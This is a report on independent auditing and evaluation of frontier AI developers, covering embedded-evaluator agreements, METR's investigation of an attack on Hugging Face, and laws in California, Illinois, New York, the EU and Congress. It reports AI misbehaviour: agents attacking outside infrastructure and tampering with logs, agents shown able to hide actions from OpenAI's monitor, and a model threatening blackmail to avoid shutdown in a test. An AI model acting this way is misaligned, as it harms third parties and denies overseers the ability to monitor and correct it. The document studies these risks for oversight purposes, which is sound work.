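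METR could not determine why the agents behaved this way. It had already said that the central question in such cases is which "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training produced them. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR wants investigators to answer that question by studying training conditions and interviewing employees as well as reading transcripts. METR's own work at OpenAI concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so it could say little about the earlier incidents during training or the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure.

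METR took no payment for the investigation, according to noze. But it depended on OpenAI for access to the evidence, and OpenAI could redact the report. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from redactions the report points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can't check this, but the assurance comes from the investigators rather than from OpenAI.

The investigation doesn't fit neatly into the four assurance levels. It took six days, less than even an AAL-1 audit, but the investigators saw kinds of internal records that many longer evaluations never include. They also had a narrow question about past events, which is much easier to answer in a week than whether a company's models are safe.

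### Reviewing a developer's own risk report

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, including one on the danger of sabotage by its models. The claim in such a report is a judgement that combines test results, safeguards and assumptions about how a model would behave. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of check a holistic review. The reviewer follows the argument from evidence to conclusion, looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of the sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits.

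This kind of review is good at finding arguments that don't support their conclusions, but it is weaker when the developer and the reviewer share an assumption. Redwood Research's sceptical blog post, *SOTA alignment assessments don't strongly...*, gives an example. Anthropic concluded, with moderate confidence, that its model Claude Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would add to the risk. That conclusion depends on its tests being reliable enough to have found them. METR's Frontier Risk Report also relies on claims about the reliability of tests, and the post argues that the evidence for these claims is weak. METR's agreement with Anthropic would therefore be weak evidence that the shared assumption is right.

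Auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another tries to find it, offer some evidence on reliability. Because the organisers know what the flaw is, they can check the evaluators' findings. It would be encouraging if evaluators found nine out of ten planted flaws, but these may be easier to find than flaws that develop on their own in a more capable model. According to the post, neither the games nor current tests of models' capabilities strongly support the claims of reliability.

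### Can evaluators give audit opinions yet?

Some researchers doubt that evaluation science is mature enough to support an audit opinion. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, says that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that systems of several agents introduce many more sources of variation.

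In a July 2025 report, AISI found that many tests for scheming relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* AISI compared them to 1970s studies in which researchers excited by apes that used signs read too much into a few striking examples. In one well-known 2025 test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a man's affair to avoid being shut down, but the researchers had kept adjusting the scenario to close off its other options.

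Researchers who run these tests reply that they are looking for what a model might do in the worst case. One example is enough to show that a model can blackmail someone, though not how often it would. This is a fair defence of using the tests to find dangers, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to say how likely those dangers are.

People who doubt the science may also support audits. Reuel is listed as an author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, and so is José Hernández-Orallo, who told Transformer that "the science of evaluation is non-existent", though they may not agree with every claim in it. *Frontier AI Auditing* addresses these doubts by limiting what an auditor may conclude. An AAL-1 auditor would report finding no evidence of a certain ability in three weeks of testing through an API, but would not declare the model safe.

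The disagreement therefore depends largely on what the auditor states in the opinion. METR and Redwood could demonstrate that agents were able to hide actions from OpenAI's monitor without needing a mature science. An auditor can likewise confirm that a company ran the tests its framework required. But nobody can yet give a well-supported estimate of the chance that a new model will scheme, and an auditor's signature would make such an estimate look more reliable than it is.

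Careful wording won't solve this completely, because readers may ignore it. Brundage and colleagues point out that the public still expects a financial audit to guarantee there is no fraud, although auditors promise much less. An AI company that passes an AAL-1 audit will probably advertise it, and many customers will never read about what the audit didn't cover.

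## Who assesses AI developers today, and how independent are they?

A handful of small research organisations assess the leading AI developers, and the developers choose them. Until recently, developers could often also decide what the assessors published. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts, which required assessors to keep their work and the contract terms confidential and to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their research. OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, whatever they found, though some declined the money.

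In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as its staff. He said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to follow and spoke of "employee-like access". OpenAI also said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

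On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
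4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This is close to what the Sarbanes-Oxley Act set up for company accounts, except that nobody inspects the auditors. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but as the National Law Review points out, it carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge. It also does not specify who counts as independent, what they must test or whether anyone outside the company will read the results. A developer could hire a friendly consultant who reports privately to its board and still claim to have honoured the Accord.

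### Anthropic lets METR in

The promises of editorial freedom became contentious once lawyers had to put them in writing. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from being embedded at one developer while working at another. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had reportedly softened.

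A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic wrote that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It would therefore let outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions.

Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, Reuters reported. Anthropic can't veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Anthropic is encouraging its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants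 six METR researchers employee-level access*.

METR is so far the only evaluator on the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators on the middle tier see less, but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. Those on the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit on the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. This is a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to keep Anthropic happy during the review.

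Even METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. The exclusion of architecture may matter most, because architecture affects how much of a model's reasoning appears in readable text, and evaluators rely heavily on that text. METR may learn enough from tests and internal documents, but not knowing a new model's architecture would make it harder to judge a claim that Anthropic can monitor the model's reasoning.

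Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that big banks get whole teams of examiners, while six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Another difference, which Krell didn't mention, is that bank examiners work for the state and a bank can't ask them to leave.

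More access helps assessors only if they have time to use it. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material during their six days at OpenAI that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

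### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. Their jobs differ so much that referring to a single agreement would be misleading.

Apollo has the widest assignment of the four. Its six staff will examine the four claims about subversion described in the previous section, which concern training, hard tests, internal use and detection. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models, including unreleased ones, checkpoints, training data, and records of what its staff changed during training. It will also make researchers available to explain them. Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the other three claims.

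METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for successful work. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access, though OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR proposed in October. The two have also tentatively agreed to another test of OpenAI's monitoring, like the one in which METR and Redwood found ways for agents to hide their actions.

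Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the review's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI pays for the computing and equipment, but Transluce takes no fee. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused.

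Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, although it will publish some of what it learns. thezvi compares this to contract work, which seems right. There's nothing wrong with a developer buying expert help, but people outside OpenAI shouldn't count it as an independent check.

The table compares the three agreements with the clearest published terms.

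| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training records and approved employees | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, privileged legal information, model architecture | Information that is infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property | Anything beyond the agreed access |
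| Limits on publishing | No veto on findings | Information from staff conversations needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

METR's work at Anthropic looks closest to AI Assurance Level 2 (AAL-2), because the team can compare records and talk to staff across the company. Transluce's pilot examines one area in depth and almost nothing beyond it, so it doesn't fit any level well.

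### Can OpenAI suppress a bad result?

Accounts of the OpenAI agreements conflict on how much control the company has over the assessments. Mother Jones, which discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. Apollo reports that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable".

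A bad result can stay private even if no one has the right to suppress it. Suppose an engineer mentions to an Apollo evaluator that one of OpenAI's monitors stopped working for two weeks. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it (attestation) or if Apollo can establish it some other way, perhaps from the monitor's logs. Otherwise, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined to confirm it and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer's passing remark may be wrong, but it gives OpenAI influence over what Apollo can publish from its conversations with staff.

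The restriction on Transluce is stricter. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its agreement "prevents us from publishing results related to internal-only models". The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. If Transluce found something alarming in a similar model, it could not publish the finding.

Transluce will give its complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can also raise disputes with the committee, so those directors would see material that the public couldn't. This is much better than giving the findings only to the managers whose work Transluce assessed, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

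Even so, these terms are a clear improvement on the contracts of 2025. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Readers can now take into account that OpenAI refused to provide certain training records, whereas under the older contracts they might not have known that anyone had asked for the records.

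### Is it "employee-like" access?

The critics have the stronger case on access, which was the subject of Altman's promise in September. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

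In interviews, staff can point an evaluator to undocumented problems. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, but these are less informative if the company approves the interviewees in advance.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, wrote that OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce and OpenAI plan to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

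OpenAI presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Accord calls only for an independent assessment of controls, which the programme plausibly provides, but the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. A narrow assessment can still be valuable, as the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed, so the shortfall matters most if OpenAI later treats these pilots as a substitute for the access it promised.

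### The October dismissals

Between the pledge and the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

Korbak, one of three AI safety researchers fired by OpenAI, wrote that the company told him verbally that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni, another of the three, said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter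 to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three researchers argued that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly, and urged the company to keep its promise on outside assessors.

OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote that an internal investigation had "uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* carries their full statement. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said they agreed with the letter that being able to monitor advanced models is important. They did not describe the breach, saying that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in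 dispute over AI risks* (2026) also noted the lack of detail.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and an employer would say "we can't discuss it" whether or not its reasons were good. Korbak's fear that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR has not come true so far, since METR is one of the four assessors. But even if OpenAI was justified, an employee who remembers what happened to METR's main contact has a reason to say as little as possible to the next evaluator. Written rules on what staff may share with assessors would help, and would make a future dismissal easier to judge.

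### Do assessors publish bad news?

An assessor's record shows whether it publishes the criticism its contracts allow, and METR's includes at least one unfavourable verdict. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI systems automating AI research, and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). It found that a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model offered little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. This suggests that a developer can tolerate public criticism from an assessor, at least when the criticism concerns the quality of a report rather than a scandal.

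METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also shows the limits of METR's position at the time. Much of the evidence was not public, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right not to publish it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, each participant approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

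Readers of an assessment cannot see any criticisms the assessors chose to leave out. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator who wrote California's new laws on AI auditors, has heard the same from evaluators.

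Refusing payment, as Transluce has done, removes only part of this pressure. A nonprofit that evaluates frontier models needs access to them, and only a few companies can provide that access. If one stops cooperating, the nonprofit loses a large part of its purpose and much of its appeal to donors and new staff.

### Ratings, certificates and insurance

Organisations that don't depend on access can be more outspoken, but they see far less. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an index in which a panel of experts gives developers letter grades based on public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Donations fund the institute, so developers don't pay for their grades. However, it has called for a pause in AI development, and a developer with a poor grade can dismiss it as a campaigner.

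With the questionnaire, the panel again relies on what companies report about themselves. For example, OpenAI answered that METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs had tested early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release. The panel could ask those testers whether this was true, but it couldn't inspect the model or find out what OpenAI had chosen not to mention. The index is useful mainly because someone has gathered scattered information and judged it, as John Moody did with his early bond grades. But bond ratings can be tested against regular defaults, and the index has no equivalent test for its grades.

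Commercial certification has so far covered developers' procedures. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI systems, much like ISO 14001 in how it works. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. The certificate may reassure a business customer that someone is responsible for reviewing risks, but it provides little evidence about whether a new model can help build a weapon.

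Some insurers are trying to follow the model of Underwriters Laboratories. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. An insurer has good reason to want strict audits because it pays for losses. But ordinary business insurance covers only ordinary losses, such as the cost of a refund that an agent wrongly promised a customer. Insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums, and none has enough money to pay for a very large catastrophe.

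### A clearinghouse for auditors

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, proposes a federal body that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign auditors to audits, so that developers would not choose or pay their auditors directly. Caroline Siegel Singh, who co-wrote the paper, compares the present arrangement to the bond-rating business before 2008, when issuers could shop for the rating they wanted. Anthropic has also endorsed paying evaluators from a shared pool.

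Pooling audit fees in a clearinghouse would make assessors less dependent on a few clients. Suppose six developers each spend $2 million a year on audits. An assessor that earns equal fees from three of them loses a third of its income if one drops it. If the clearinghouse pays, the assessor loses no income by upsetting a developer. But if joining is optional, an angry developer can leave and take a sixth of the $12 million budget, so the soft pressure to please developers might move from the assessors to the clearinghouse. A compulsory fee, like the one that supports the PCAOB, would prevent this.

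Gujarat's central assignment of auditors is harder to copy, because it drew at random on dozens of audit firms, while AI assessors are few and specialised. Apollo tests for scheming and SecureBio reviews biological risks, so neither can replace the other. If only two organisations can do a particular job, a developer will soon be assigned the same one again, and if only one can, random assignment is impossible. Central assignment would still prevent developers from rewarding lenient assessors with more work. But a developer could answer a tough assessor's questions slowly, so the clearinghouse would also need rules on access.

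The supply of evaluators is the tightest constraint. Placing six evaluators at each of six developers would take 36 people if none could work at two developers at once, and 72 if each also had to spend a year away after every year inside. Most would need skills that developers pay very well for. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter urging companies to admit several evaluation groups, all with the same access as the companies' own safety staff. Admitting several groups would make it harder for a developer to favour one of them, but would multiply the number of evaluators needed.

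Large consultancies could supply enough auditors. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is already working with Anthropic on testing Anthropic's models. But Accenture also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to business customers, so it has much more to lose than an audit fee. Arthur Andersen's experience with Enron suggests that an auditor in this position needs close oversight, however skilled its staff are. The clearinghouse would have to decide in its accreditation rules whether such a firm qualifies, and excluding it would further shrink the pool of auditors.

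### California's proposals

In November 2026 a panel of four experts convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued a report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The panel recommends that the state license auditors, known as independent verification organizations under SB 813, and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise. CalMatters reports that the panel also asks the state to consider assigning evaluations itself. Regulators would receive unredacted findings.

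Licensing gives the state power over a bad auditor, but the state might hesitate to use it when there are very few auditors. If only four organisations held licences and the state revoked one, the remaining three might not have the staff to take over its work. The accounting industry had a similar problem after Arthur Andersen collapsed. The state could reduce this risk by suspending individuals or ordering another team to repeat an assessment, and revoking licences only in the worst cases.

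State assignment has the same strengths and weaknesses as the federal version, except for one advantage. A developer couldn't leave the scheme to avoid an assessor it disliked, because Newsom's panel wants independent testing to be mandatory. The panel also suggests funding CalCompute, a public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors. If independent researchers could use CalCompute to learn how to test models, the supply of evaluators might slowly grow.

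A rule giving regulators the unredacted findings would help most while the market remains small, because it would work even with few developers and auditors. Developers worry that a public report could reveal trade secrets, and evaluators worry that redactions will hide evidence of risk. A confidential report to a regulator would partly address both concerns. Transluce's agreement keeps its findings about OpenAI's internal-only models from the public, but state officials could read them under such a rule. The regulator would need secure storage and staff who understand the reports, and it would have to recruit those staff from the same small group of experts.

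Anthropic said it was encouraged that the report moved the discussion of independent evaluation forward. The recommendations have no force until lawmakers act. Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom as governor, promised to move quickly with the legislature on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", which leaves the auditing proposals' future less certain.

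## What do AI laws offer a developer that is audited or reports an incident?

AI laws offer a developer very little for being audited or reporting an incident. Several require incident reports and a few require outside audits, but none gives frontier developers anything like the EPA's penalty reduction for disclosing and fixing a violation. California came closest to rewarding audits. The first draft of its SB 813 would have shielded developers of certified models from most injury lawsuits, but under the final law an audit only counts as relevant evidence in court.

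### What developers must report in California

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

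A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The definition is narrow, since theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if it does so outside a test meant to provoke the deception and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

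Under that definition, OpenAI may not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, and lawyers could dispute whether the agents' tampering with logs met the test for deception. In California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Newsom asked for advice on widening the definition to cover the kinds of loss of control that large developers had recently disclosed.

Under California's SB 53, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if a large developer fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework or makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The law sets no lower penalty for prompt disclosure, but it exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so a developer can report an incident to the state without making it public.

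SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. An earlier draft did, and would have sent the results to the Attorney General, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The committee listed several other California bills that had lost similar requirements, and concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit AI and by what standards. It based this conclusion on a letter in which industry groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". Their claim has some merit, but they wrote the letter to oppose AB 1405, a bill meant to supply some of the missing rules.

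### Who may audit an AI developer?

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to Mondaq. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or audit a company in which they have an interest that could impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible at the company for the matter being audited. Each report must describe the audit's limitations, and auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years.

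The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes a 2025 draft of the bill that also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for a year afterwards. That rule is missing from Mondaq's account of the final law. If lawmakers dropped it, they left a gap, because the hope of a well-paid job can influence an auditor as much as a fee can.

A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. This definition fits a check on whether a developer followed its framework much better than a test of whether a model can help build a weapon, so some of METR's and Apollo's work may fall outside the registration rules.

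SB 813 adds an upper tier of auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), that developers can choose to hire. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. The state must also set up procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation.

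SB 813 allows an IVO to take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. This rule wouldn't have fixed the audits in Gujarat, where plants could choose an auditor they expected to be lenient without tying the fee to the result. SB 813 also lets developers choose their IVO.

Newsom's order of 18 September brought the deadlines for both laws forward. It requires California to publish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027 and, in a separate paragraph, to open the registry of auditors by 1 December 2027. Mondaq gives both dates for the registry, but only the December date is correct. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) supports this reading. California will therefore publish the entry requirements for its upper tier seven months before it has to open the basic registry.

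### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

SB 813 went through several versions in 18 months, and the legal protection for developers changed more than anything else.

| Version | What a certificate or audit would do in an injury lawsuit |
| --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Defeat the claim, unless the misconduct was intentional |
| April 2025 | Create a presumption that the developer took due care, which contrary evidence could overcome |
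| January 2026 | Nothing |
| July 2026 | Count as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, if the audit followed a standard published by the state |
| September 2026, final law | The same, if the audit followed a standard "identified" under the law |

Under the first version of the bill, the Attorney General would have approved private bodies to certify AI models and applications. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of these bodies and thought only a handful of others would qualify, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The committee described the proposed protection as near total immunity, and the bill's author agreed to replace it with the presumption of due care.

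The presumption would probably have given the defendant little extra protection, because the injured person in an ordinary negligence case already has to prove that the defendant was careless. Evidence of carelessness would overcome the presumption, and a plaintiff without such evidence would normally lose anyway.

By January 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a draft that would set up a state commission and IVOs. From that draft onwards, the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) mention no protection from lawsuits. A committee amendment in July added the "relevant to" clause in response to comments from interested groups.

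Then, on 24 August, lawmakers removed the commission and the state's duty to write audit standards, but kept the clause about lawsuits, which depends on an audit following a standard. The next day, the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI, objected in a letter that the bill didn't explain who identifies a standard, by what process, or how a court should decide whether it applies. The final law requires the agency to convene working groups on "the identification of standards" but doesn't answer those questions. Until the agency does, a developer that pays for an audit can't be sure it will count under the lawsuit clause.

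### Would a safe harbour have made AI safer?

A safe harbour protects a firm from some liability if it meets stated conditions. Supporters argued that AI changes too fast for an ordinary agency to write good rules. They said independent experts could update standards more quickly, and legal certainty would give developers a reason to meet them. A voluntary scheme does need to attract developers. Certification might win them customers, but protection from lawsuits would be worth much more to a company that expects to be sued.

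The Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a certified AI application for self-driving vehicles. A transport company notices serious safety problems with it, puts the vehicles on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the March 2025 draft, the pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from the developer or the transport company.

The shield may do more harm by weakening prevention than by being unfair. For example, a developer might discover a flaw after its model has been certified. Fixing the flaw would cost $2 million, and leaving it would carry a 10% chance of causing $50 million in injuries. Under ordinary liability, leaving the flaw would cost the developer $5 million on average, so it would pay for the repair. With the shield, it would expect to pay no damages and would need some other reason to make the repair. The committee also warned that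 companies using a certified model would have a reason to avoid examining its dangers, because their findings could later be evidence that they had caused harm intentionally. Earlier sections described the same incentive in environmental law.

Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers for injured people, argued that the shield wasn't needed because a company that meets a good standard can already tell a court so. The group also argued that an injured person shouldn't have to bear the loss if the standard is poor.

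The critics have the better case against the original shield. The EPA waives penalties owed to the government, and it refuses relief when a violation causes serious harm. SB 813 would have waived compensation owed to victims, and its protection would have mattered most when somebody had been hurt. The shield also depended on whether the developer had a certificate, not on how thoroughly the certifier had reviewed the developer. Certifiers would have competed for developers who wanted legal protection, and those developers would have had a stronger reason to seek a lenient certifier than most bond issuers have had to seek a lenient rating agency.

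A law could still offer a narrower safe harbour. For example, it could reduce state penalties for a problem that an audit uncovered and the developer promptly fixed, without affecting victims' claims. No draft of SB 813 included such a provision.

The Business Software Alliance made the opposite complaint, that the final clause does too much. Once courts must treat an audit as relevant, a developer without one may have to explain to a jury why it didn't get one, and a voluntary audit becomes an expected one. Under SB 813, breaking a standard doesn't create liability by itself, but there is no similar rule for skipping the audit. People who want more audits may see this pressure as an advantage.

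An audit can also harm the developer that paid for it. If the auditor lists six problems and the developer has fixed two by the time somebody gets hurt, the report will help the victim's case more than the developer's defence. That risk might lead a careful company to fix all six, but it might lead a less careful one to order a narrow audit that is unlikely to find them.

### Illinois, New York, Europe and Congress

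| Law or proposal | Incident reports | Outside audit | Who may do it | What the developer gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | No | Not applicable | Its reports stay out of public records |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Largely as in California | Every year, from 2028 | A third party that discloses how it manages conflicts of interest | Mainly compliance |
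| New York's RAISE Act | Within 72 hours | No | Not applicable | Mainly compliance |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Within 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | Under the Code, with exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators | A simpler way to show compliance, and some credit when the Commission sets a fine |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Not a main feature | Twice a year | Federally licensed IVOs | Mainly compliance |

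Illinois has gone furthest among the American states. Its legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, with public support from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Governor Pritzker signalled that he would sign it. The bill would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to give auditors all the material they reasonably need. The auditor would report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. State officials could see the report, and the public would get a high-level summary.

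Illinois's SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to the California Assembly committee. Accountants have had such standards since 1939, but evaluators of frontier AI are still debating theirs. An auditor can probably establish whether a developer ran the tests in its framework, but will have much less basis for judging whether those tests were any good. SB 315 mostly requires auditors to check compliance.

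New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers less time to report an incident than California's SB 53 does, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, it ties the penalty to the severity of the violation and offers no reduction for self-reporting.

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Act doesn't require an outside evaluator, but the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, while Meta refused. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception could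 be important while there are so few evaluators.

The EU also comes closest to rewarding self-disclosure. When national authorities fine companies over AI systems such as hiring tools, they must consider whether the company itself reported the violation. The separate rules on fines for general-purpose models don't list this factor, though they require the Commission to take into account a developer's commitments under the Code.

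Congress has considered an approach closer to financial auditing. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. A federal centre would license IVOs, set rules on their conflicts of interest, receive their results and refer problems to the Attorney General. Large developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records. Unlike California's IVOs, these would have guaranteed work and answer to a federal body, but developers would still choose which one to hire.

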